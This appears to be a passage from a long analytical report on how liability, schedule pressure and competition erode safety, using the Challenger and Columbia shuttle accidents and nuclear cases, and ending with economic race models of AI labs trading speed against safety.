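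Rothwell also changed his mind. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes his later conclusion that the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy. Without the Act, a utility would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded the value of the firm, and victims might receive less than they would under the Act. This is a good defence of the Act as a way of compensating victims, but the owner's incentive to prevent the largest accidents is weakened with or without the Act, because bankruptcy also limits the owner's loss.

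The owner may lose a lot even in a smaller accident. General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, had to arrange $412m of credit to buy replacement power. State regulators stopped it from earning a return on its investment in the plant, and customers did not contribute to the clean-up, estimated at $1bn, until after the undamaged reactor restarted in October 1985. Dubin and Rothwell note that the public can lose less from a nuclear accident than the owner does, and show how much the division of losses depends on state regulators. A utility will install safety equipment sooner if it can charge customers for it, but has less reason to prevent an accident if customers can be charged for the losses.

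### Whether safety pays

*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020) found that organisations providing a safe workplace were less likely to survive and survived for a shorter time. The study covered more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years. It is the largest test in this report of the claim, which safety campaigners often make to companies, that safety pays.

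*Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, an Oregon State University announcement by Rosbach, reports that organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, with the strongest effect among older and larger organisations. The researchers judged safety by compensation claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days or were likely to disable them permanently. They counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. Organisations with more than 100 employees had better odds of survival if they had claims, until those claims passed about $9m in a single quarter, which hardly any company will ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and high claim costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing organisations.

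The announcement's headline overstates this finding. The researchers counted injuries, and a firm's injury count is a poor guide to what it spends on safety. A busy company with long shifts will probably have more injuries than a quiet one of the same size, and better prospects too. A firm that stays open for 20 years also has more time to record a claim than one that closes after two, so any comparison has to correct for how long each firm operated. The researchers say their data cannot explain why claims are associated with survival, yet they also say they have refuted the idea that improving worker safety improves profits. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured survival rather than profit and did not assign firms to be safe or unsafe.

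The study seriously weakens the belief that the market weeds out firms that injure their workers. If the market did so reliably, large firms with claims should have done worse, but they did better. The study is much weaker evidence about process safety, because ordinary injury claims are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

The evidence that safety raises profits is weaker. Waste Advantage's *7 ways to improve operations without sacrificing worker safety* (2018), an extract from the Harvard Business Review, contends that virtually all injuries are preventable and that safety and good operations go together. They may well do so in well-run companies, but good managers with money to spend could produce both, in which case a safety programme alone would not raise profits. Pagell and colleagues accept that some firms are both safer and more competitive, but say that these firms are not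 the norm. Experimental evidence on workplace inspections shows no detectable loss of jobs, which is more encouraging about the cost of safety but does not show that safety is profitable.

Some savings from safety are large enough to estimate. Dubin and Rothwell report that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, operator error caused more than 700 forced shutdowns of American reactors and over 23,000 hours of lost running time. At the price they use, seven cents a kilowatt-hour, an idle 850-megawatt reactor loses about $60,000 of electricity an hour, so the industry lost roughly $1.4bn. The 2010 survey of nuclear plants found fewer unplanned shutdowns where the safety culture scored higher, which gives some reason to think better safety management would prevent some of these losses.

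An owner would not necessarily recover the cost of safety systems through avoided shutdowns alone. The $1.4bn lost to operator error comes to between $1.5m and $2m per reactor per year when spread over a decade and somewhat fewer than 100 reactors. Dubin and Rothwell assume that the first plants to install the post-Three Mile Island systems would pay $17m. If the systems halved the time lost to operator error, avoided shutdowns would take about 20 years to cover that cost. To justify the expense, an owner would also have to count the reduced risk of an accident, the benefit that owners and managers are most likely to undervalue.

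### When the cost is mistaken and when it is real

A company overestimates the cost of safety when it includes procedures and paperwork that don't make work safer, or when the savings go to a different department from the one that pays. If the maintenance manager pays for better training and the production manager gets the extra running time, neither sees both the cost and the saving. A manager's own experience can also make safety look too expensive, because a few years without an accident provide almost no information about a 1% risk. Better accounts and data shared between companies would help in all these cases, and the company itself would benefit from correcting the error.

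Safety costs a firm more than it returns when most of the harm would fall on other people and nobody can make the firm pay for it. Customers may also be unable to tell a safe supplier from a dangerous one, so they will not pay extra for safety. Giving the owner better information about the risk does not help in these cases, because an owner with $300m at stake who knows the true probabilities will cut the safety programme with more confidence. Somebody has to change what the owner stands to lose or require the precaution directly.

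Some safety spending is also bad value for everyone. In the worked example, spending $4m a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least 0.4 percentage points. Lowering the chance from 1% to 0.8% would bring an expected benefit of only $2m a year, and the money would do more good if spent on another hazard. A manager may reject such a measure even in an organisation with a good safety culture.

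The distinction between the firm's interest and the manager's matters most for large companies. BP cut budgets before the explosion at Texas City, even though it could have paid for the damage many times over. Limited liability therefore explains those cuts poorly, and the short horizon of a manager who holds the post for five years explains them better.

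## How schedule and budget pressure changes what an organisation accepts

An organisation can come to accept more danger without anyone deciding to. Many people may each cut a different precaution and, when no accident follows, conclude that it was unnecessary. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential account of how these small savings add up. Rasmussen began by designing control systems for hazardous plants in Denmark, but accident records led him to study the operators and later their managers.

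### Towards a boundary nobody can see

Rasmussen pictures all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm goes bankrupt; beyond the second, staff have more work than they will tolerate; and beyond the third, the work goes wrong, which may cause an accident if nobody can reverse the mistake. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move practice closer to the third boundary. People also vary their methods all the time, because no procedure covers every situation. This variation, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules, would have no consistent direction without those two pressures.

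People notice cost and workload every day, but they rarely notice the safety boundary. When somebody bypasses one of a plant's layers of defence, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How far one person can safely go also depends on which defences others have already weakened. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, berths and timetable had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how all their decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that in such cases, if the final slip had been prevented, a later one would have triggered the accident instead.

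Reason describes a similar process as a balance between production and protection. Revenue from production pays for protection. Managers spend more on protection after an accident, then sacrifice it for production again in years without one. They may even use a safety improvement to increase production. His example is the Davy lamp, which was designed to give miners light without igniting gas. Mine owners used it to work seams that had been too dangerous before, and explosions became more common.

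For the same reason, Rasmussen doubted that wide safety margins would last. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation was and let them practise working near it. He thought safety culture campaigns could keep people back from the boundary, but only while the campaigns were kept up.

Rasmussen's model has no measured quantities, so nobody can use it to estimate how close a plant is to the boundary or how fast it is moving. It also assumes that people do not see the danger, but NASA kept flying the shuttle even though its engineers saw the damage after many flights.

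### How an anomaly becomes normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) as the "normalisation of deviance". As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises the idea, people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. Engineers see something the design did not predict, analyse it, and record why they consider the risk acceptable. When the next flight lands safely, they count it as support for their analysis. They then judge the next anomaly against the last one instead of the original design. Vaughan thought most of the people involved had followed the rules in good faith, whereas some critics think managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

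A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's final launch. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38%. Even at 1 in 10, it would have been 8%.

### The O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a private contractor, built the shuttle's two booster rockets from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty was meant to keep hot gas from reaching them. According to the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, cost was NASA's main concern when it awarded the contract in 1973. Thiokol came last of four bidders on design and development and tied for second overall, but its price was the lowest.

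In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although the design required it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos. The first, sent in 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and the second was sent in 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

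| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches, the first such damage in flight | Did not raise it at the next flight's top-level readiness review |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
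| February 1984 | Two joints had eroded on the same flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory, and flew on |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), soot had passed the first ring and heat had reached the second | Accepted the condition as undesirable but tolerable |
| April 1985 | A first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second ring had also eroded | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

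The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, said the calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for this nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that a leak test at too low a pressure had missed a faulty seal, and that later nozzles would have a stronger test.

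The leak test itself contributed to the problem by forcing air through the joint and leaving holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew the test could do this, but they accepted the higher pressure because it showed that the ring could seal.

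The Presidential Commission found that NASA was aiming for 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990 but had strained its resources to manage nine in 1985. It had too few spare parts, and some contract staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, the shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned lift-off, a serious incident that investigators attributed largely to fatigue and shift work.

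It is harder to show that the schedule affected decisions about the O-rings. Two NASA officials said in interviews that the agency had approved the 1983 waiver of the backup rule so that a flight could go ahead the following week, but the official who signed it denied this. In December 1985, Thiokol's Brian Russell recommended that NASA close its file on the erosion, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old problems closed.

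### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's shuttle launch. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills a gap more slowly, so Thiokol's engineers arranged a telephone conference with NASA that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

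Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

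Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that on this occasion the engineers had to prove that it was not. Lund said much the same, and added that he only noticed the reversal several days later. The engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because they had little data on cold O-rings and seals had survived earlier flights. An organisation that demands such proof will nearly always go ahead, however worried its experts are.

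The existing data supported the engineers better than anyone realised that night. Managers looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F (24°C), and saw no pattern. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300.

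That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of temperature, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test on those joints. Among the 15 flights after the change, the joints between segments were damaged on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the odds against all four cold flights being among the six with damage would still be about 90 to 1.

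The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about Thiokol's objection. The Presidential Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference. The next morning the joint was at about 31°F (−1°C). It leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure Thiokol was under. Boisjoly felt its management was under a lot of pressure to launch. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other flights. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

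### Columbia and the limits of reform

NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The Commission had blamed reliance on the shuttle for "relentless pressure" to fly more often, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* also lists measures to reduce how often the shuttle had to fly. The government moved many payloads to unmanned rockets.

The shuttle then flew 87 times without losing another crew. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of that would have been about 3%. One accident in 25 flights is too little data to estimate the earlier risk reliably, but the reforms probably made the shuttle safer for a time.

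On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing and breached its heat protection. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. In October 2002, a piece hit one of the boosters. NASA kept flying and postponed the deadline for explaining that foam loss until after Columbia's launch. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers, like Thiokol's in 1986, had been expected to prove that the situation was unsafe.

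According to the Board, the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. Managers were also trying to have a section of the International Space Station ready for launch by 19 February 2004. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the Board's account of the organisational causes, which include lean budgets, schedule pressure and mistakenly treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one. The executive summary published by Spaceflight Now gives these factors as much weight as the foam.

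NASA's safety staff could do little to counter schedule and budget pressure because they depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check. According to Warwick's Flightglobal article on the report, the Board wanted NASA to set up an independent engineering authority. The Board also doubted that renewed vigilance after the accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. Reason's cycle, in which organisations spend on protection and then trade it away, would also suggest that the improvement would not last.

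Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, so the resemblance it describes is not independent support for her theory. The record of foam strikes, however, does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

### Pressure without a rival

NASA had no commercial rival for the Challenger or Columbia launches. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for commercial satellites, but Challenger's main cargo was a NASA communications satellite and Columbia was on a research mission. NASA's production pressure came mainly from the White House and Congress, which set its budget, and from its own promises of cheap, routine spaceflight. Rasmussen lists Chernobyl among the accidents caused by pressure for cost-effectiveness in an "aggressive, competitive environment", but there was no market there, so only the cost-effectiveness part of his explanation could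 apply.

There was some competitive pressure in the Challenger case. NASA had promised launch dates to satellite companies, and the Commission thought that such commitments may sometimes have obscured engineering concerns. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that NASA might give Thiokol's work to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem soon. This threat was a reason to make the rocket safer, but six months later the wish to please NASA helped persuade Thiokol to approve the launch. The effect of competitive pressure seems to depend on whether the customer wants safety or speed.

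The common argument therefore does not need its second premise to explain drift, although competition could still make drift faster or more common.

### Whether a good culture is enough

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident, that some systems will have accidents whatever their culture. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee (interactive complexity), and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Perrow thought that small failures in such systems would eventually combine into a large one, however conscientious the staff were, and that additional safety devices might make this worse by adding parts that can interact. He concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

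Challenger does not fit this description well, and Perrow did not regard it as a normal accident. A single joint failed in a way that engineers had warned about for years, and they had the entire evening before the launch to discuss it. A better culture could probably have prevented the launch, even if Perrow is right about other systems.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic than Perrow. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which all seemed to have far fewer serious accidents than his theory would suggest. Leaders in these "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, and staff trained constantly and checked one another's work. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing on a carrier, and in a crisis authority passed to whoever knew most about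 the problem.

The Berkeley team chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Accident investigators have the opposite problem, because they study organisations that have had accidents and cannot tell whether safer ones share the same faults. The team's organisations were also public bodies or regulated monopolies, so it is unclear whether such habits would last in a company that could lose its customers.

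The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of near misses, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

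Some of the precautions created new dangers. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. It had been watching the early-warning radar station there, so that commanders would not mistake a breakdown in communications for a Soviet attack. If the bomber had crashed into the station, it could have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent. Sagan also found that military units often hid or explained away their failures, which made it hard for others to learn from them. He had expected the evidence to support the high-reliability theory, but concluded that it fitted Perrow's better.

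Someone arrived only just in time to stop the fighters in Wisconsin, which can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view. Counting near misses cannot settle which is right. It would be more useful to know whether the same faults recur after an organisation has investigated them, because an organisation that learns well should at least prevent that.

### Drift in hindsight

Critics of the idea of drift object that drift is visible only afterwards. Experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in the 1970s showed that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's view that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. But the official who signed the 1983 waiver testified that people in the programme had considered the booster one of their least worrying components.

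Rasmussen partly concedes the point. Nobody follows every rule to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore always find someone who broke a rule, which proves little.

The O-ring record is better evidence than most because much of it predates the accident. On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a similar failure in a joint between segments could cost lives. The limits on erosion were also in writing. NASA and Thiokol at first expected no erosion, then accepted up to 0.090 inches, and then kept flying after finding 0.171 inches. Mulloy agreed when a member of the Commission suggested to him that the criteria for flying had risen with the damage. An auditor with access to the files could have noticed this change in the summer of 1985, but could not have known whether or when a shuttle would be lost.

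## Models of competition between speed and safety

NASA's safety standards slipped without a commercial rival, partly because its managers misjudged the danger. Competition could do harm even when everyone judges the risks correctly. In a race model, rivals divide their effort between speed and safety, and are usually assumed to know the risks and calculate correctly. Several economists have recently built such models of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. The models show the conditions under which acting dangerously would be a lab's best choice. They are not evidence of how labs behave, which would require data or experiments with human players.

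### A game with two labs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be either careful or fast. In a catastrophe, each lab would lose 100 and neither would get the prize. The probability of a catastrophe is 5% if both labs are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are. Labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time.

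If both labs are careful, each has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of winning the prize, for an expected gain of 47.5. Subtracting the expected loss of 5 leaves 42.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 42.5 | 2 |
| **Lab is fast** | 53 | 12.5 |

A lab gains 10.5 by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore choose speed and get 12.5 each, instead of the 42.5 each would get if both were careful, and a catastrophe becomes five times as likely. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The labs could promise each other to be careful, but each would still gain 10.5 by breaking the promise.

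A penalty on speed of more than 10.5 would lead both labs to choose to be careful, so neither would have to pay it. Raising each lab's private loss from catastrophe above 205, more than twice the prize, would have the same effect, but limited liability may keep the threat of damages below that level, as it did for the plant owner with only $300m at stake. Both labs would also choose to be careful if a fast lab beat a careful one only two times in three.

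### Skimping on safety to finish first

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that *AI & Society* published in 2016. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

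Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so a team that expects a rival to win has nothing to lose from a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. However, the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. Teams therefore choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where the gain and the loss balance, or total safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams *n* or the enmity *e* between them increases. It rises with *µ*, because cutting safety improves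 a team's chance of winning less when differences in skill are large.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *µ* at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
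| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that information makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only the precautions its lead allows, so it takes fewer when the second team is close. Adding teams can lower the risk. If *µ* is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

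These results all depend on the scoring rule, under which each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The rule leaves out precautions that also improve the product and any benefit to a lab from customers' trust. The teams also choose only once and cannot respond to a rival's actions, which matters a good deal for the finding about information.

### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Money and computing power that a firm puts into speed improve its chance of being first but leave less for safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

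The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. In an announcement by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

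The two-lab game can produce the same result. If each lab's loss from a catastrophe rises from 100 to 160, two fast labs each expect to lose 2.5. A lab that switched to being careful would expect to lose 7. A lab that closed down would expect to lose 20, assuming that its rival, still fast, had a 12.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. So both keep racing, although each would gain 39.5 if both were careful.

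This conclusion holds only if nobody can escape the danger by leaving the industry. A company that sells its refineries no longer faces the risk of refinery explosions, so the argument does not apply to most industries where people have studied safety culture.

More resources for every firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk changes at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. They suggest that companies investing billions in the race may ask for regulation simply because common rules would benefit them. In the original two-lab game, each lab would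 gain 30 from a rule that bound both.

### When rivals slow down unaided

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

A small change to the two-lab game is enough to remove the dilemma. Suppose one fast lab raises the probability of catastrophe to 25% and a second does not raise it further. A lab with a careful rival now does better by being careful (42.5 against 35), while a lab with a fast rival still does better by being fast (12.5 against −10). The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both are fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

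A lab with a fast rival faces a 25% chance of catastrophe whatever it does, so the cost of a catastrophe does not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar result for decisions about when to deploy a system. If all players share the catastrophe, its cost is the same under each option a player compares and cancels out, so even a huge catastrophe does not deter anyone. This holds only for a player whose own restraint would not reduce the risk. In the altered game, a lab with a careful rival can still keep the risk at 5%, so the cost does affect its decision.

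*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most careful treatment of voluntary restraint. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Neither firm controls the pace of safety research, which advances at a constant rate *g*, a fraction of full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The firms' choices depend on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced.

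| Hazard | Outcome | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | The firms race | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | They may race, or keep pace with safety research | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Constant racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is | Above 1 |

Below the lower limit, the firms have no dilemma, because both earn more by racing together than by slowing down together. Outsiders might strongly prefer that they slow down, since the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. If the firms also had to count the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of danger.

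Between the limits, both firms would rather slow down, but neither wants to do it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that is slightly ahead considers slowing until its rival catches up. The leader slows if the rival would then join it in slowing down, but not if the rival would keep racing throughout, because slowing alone would reduce the leader's total expected profit by about 1.5%. Above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if the rival never does.

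Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed instead of half, the limits in the table would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A firm would then gain less by racing, because a firm that kept pace with safety research would move nearly as fast.

In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race permanently if it does. The threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival responds, and if progress stays hidden long enough, neither firm will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who follow a firm's internal work and can report on it.

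Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information. Teams in their model choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, which is more realistic because real labs can change their plans from month to month. However, firms in their model can only get ahead of safety research, not cut it, and cuts are what most critics of the labs fear.

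### Separating the contest from the shared danger

Labs might race because they want to beat each other, or because each bears only part of the danger it creates. The two-lab game suggests that the first reason is stronger. Both labs would be careful if a coin toss decided the prize regardless of what they did. If each lab instead counted its rival's loss of 100 as well as its own, both would still choose to be fast, but only by a small margin.

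Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two reasons separately. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. The value of a month, *V*, is the net reduction in danger from taking one more month.

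With *N* labs and a monthly discount rate *r*, the labs accept another month's delay on these terms:

- Under a common rule that binds every lab, they accept it if *V* is at least *r*. The only cost of waiting is that the profits come later.
- If labs choose separately but speed does not affect who wins, they accept it if *V* is at least *Nr*. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger, so the reduction has to be *N* times as large.
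- If labs race for the prize, they accept it only if *V* is at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner.

If there are three labs, the discount rate is 0.25% a month and the winner takes half the industry's value, the three thresholds are 0.25%, 0.75% and 8.3% a month. Nearly all of the last figure comes from the contest. This figure is based on a value of *κ* at which a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

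| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
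| Three labs, common rule, any delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan then chose *κ* so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that labs are racing, or of how dangerous a race would be. It adds the 69 months and the split between the two causes. Capability work continues even at 0.06% of a lab's computing power, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, that 0.06% is more than all the computing power the lab had at the start.

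The split also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, after making each lab bear all the danger it adds, closes only 39%. The average is 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. Because the two causes multiply each other, the 91% should not be quoted by itself as the share of the danger that competition causes.

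One lab slowing down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a lab slowing down first, but in both models rivals slow down somewhat in response to a large slowdown.

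### Audits without a speed limit

Safety audits do not slow the race in Gan's model. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for audits but contains no rule on speed. If an auditor made every lab raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, each lab would still gain as much as before from arriving early. Racing labs would speed up, from 50% to 75% of computing power, because the extra safety research makes speed less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

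A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit, so the result is not an argument against audits. The result also depends on the odd assumption that labs don't need income from customers during the period. A lab in Gan's model can spend 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on capability, leaving none for customers, because only the value it holds at the end of the period counts. Real labs need customer income to pay for their chips, so a safety requirement would probably take some computing power away from capability research and slow them a little.

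The effect of audits would also depend on what happens when a lab fails one. An auditor who can delay the next model in effect limits how fast the lab can move. The AI Futures Project's example includes a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group estimates, again by judgement rather than measurement, that this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

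Gan finds that the race would slow only under a common rule or if every lab published its capability research immediately. With immediate publication, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the research it shared. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### When competition favours safety

Competition can also make firms hesitate. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release a new AI system now or test it privately and wait. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. But its release also shows whether the technology is safe, and because the two systems are similar, the other firm learns from it for free.

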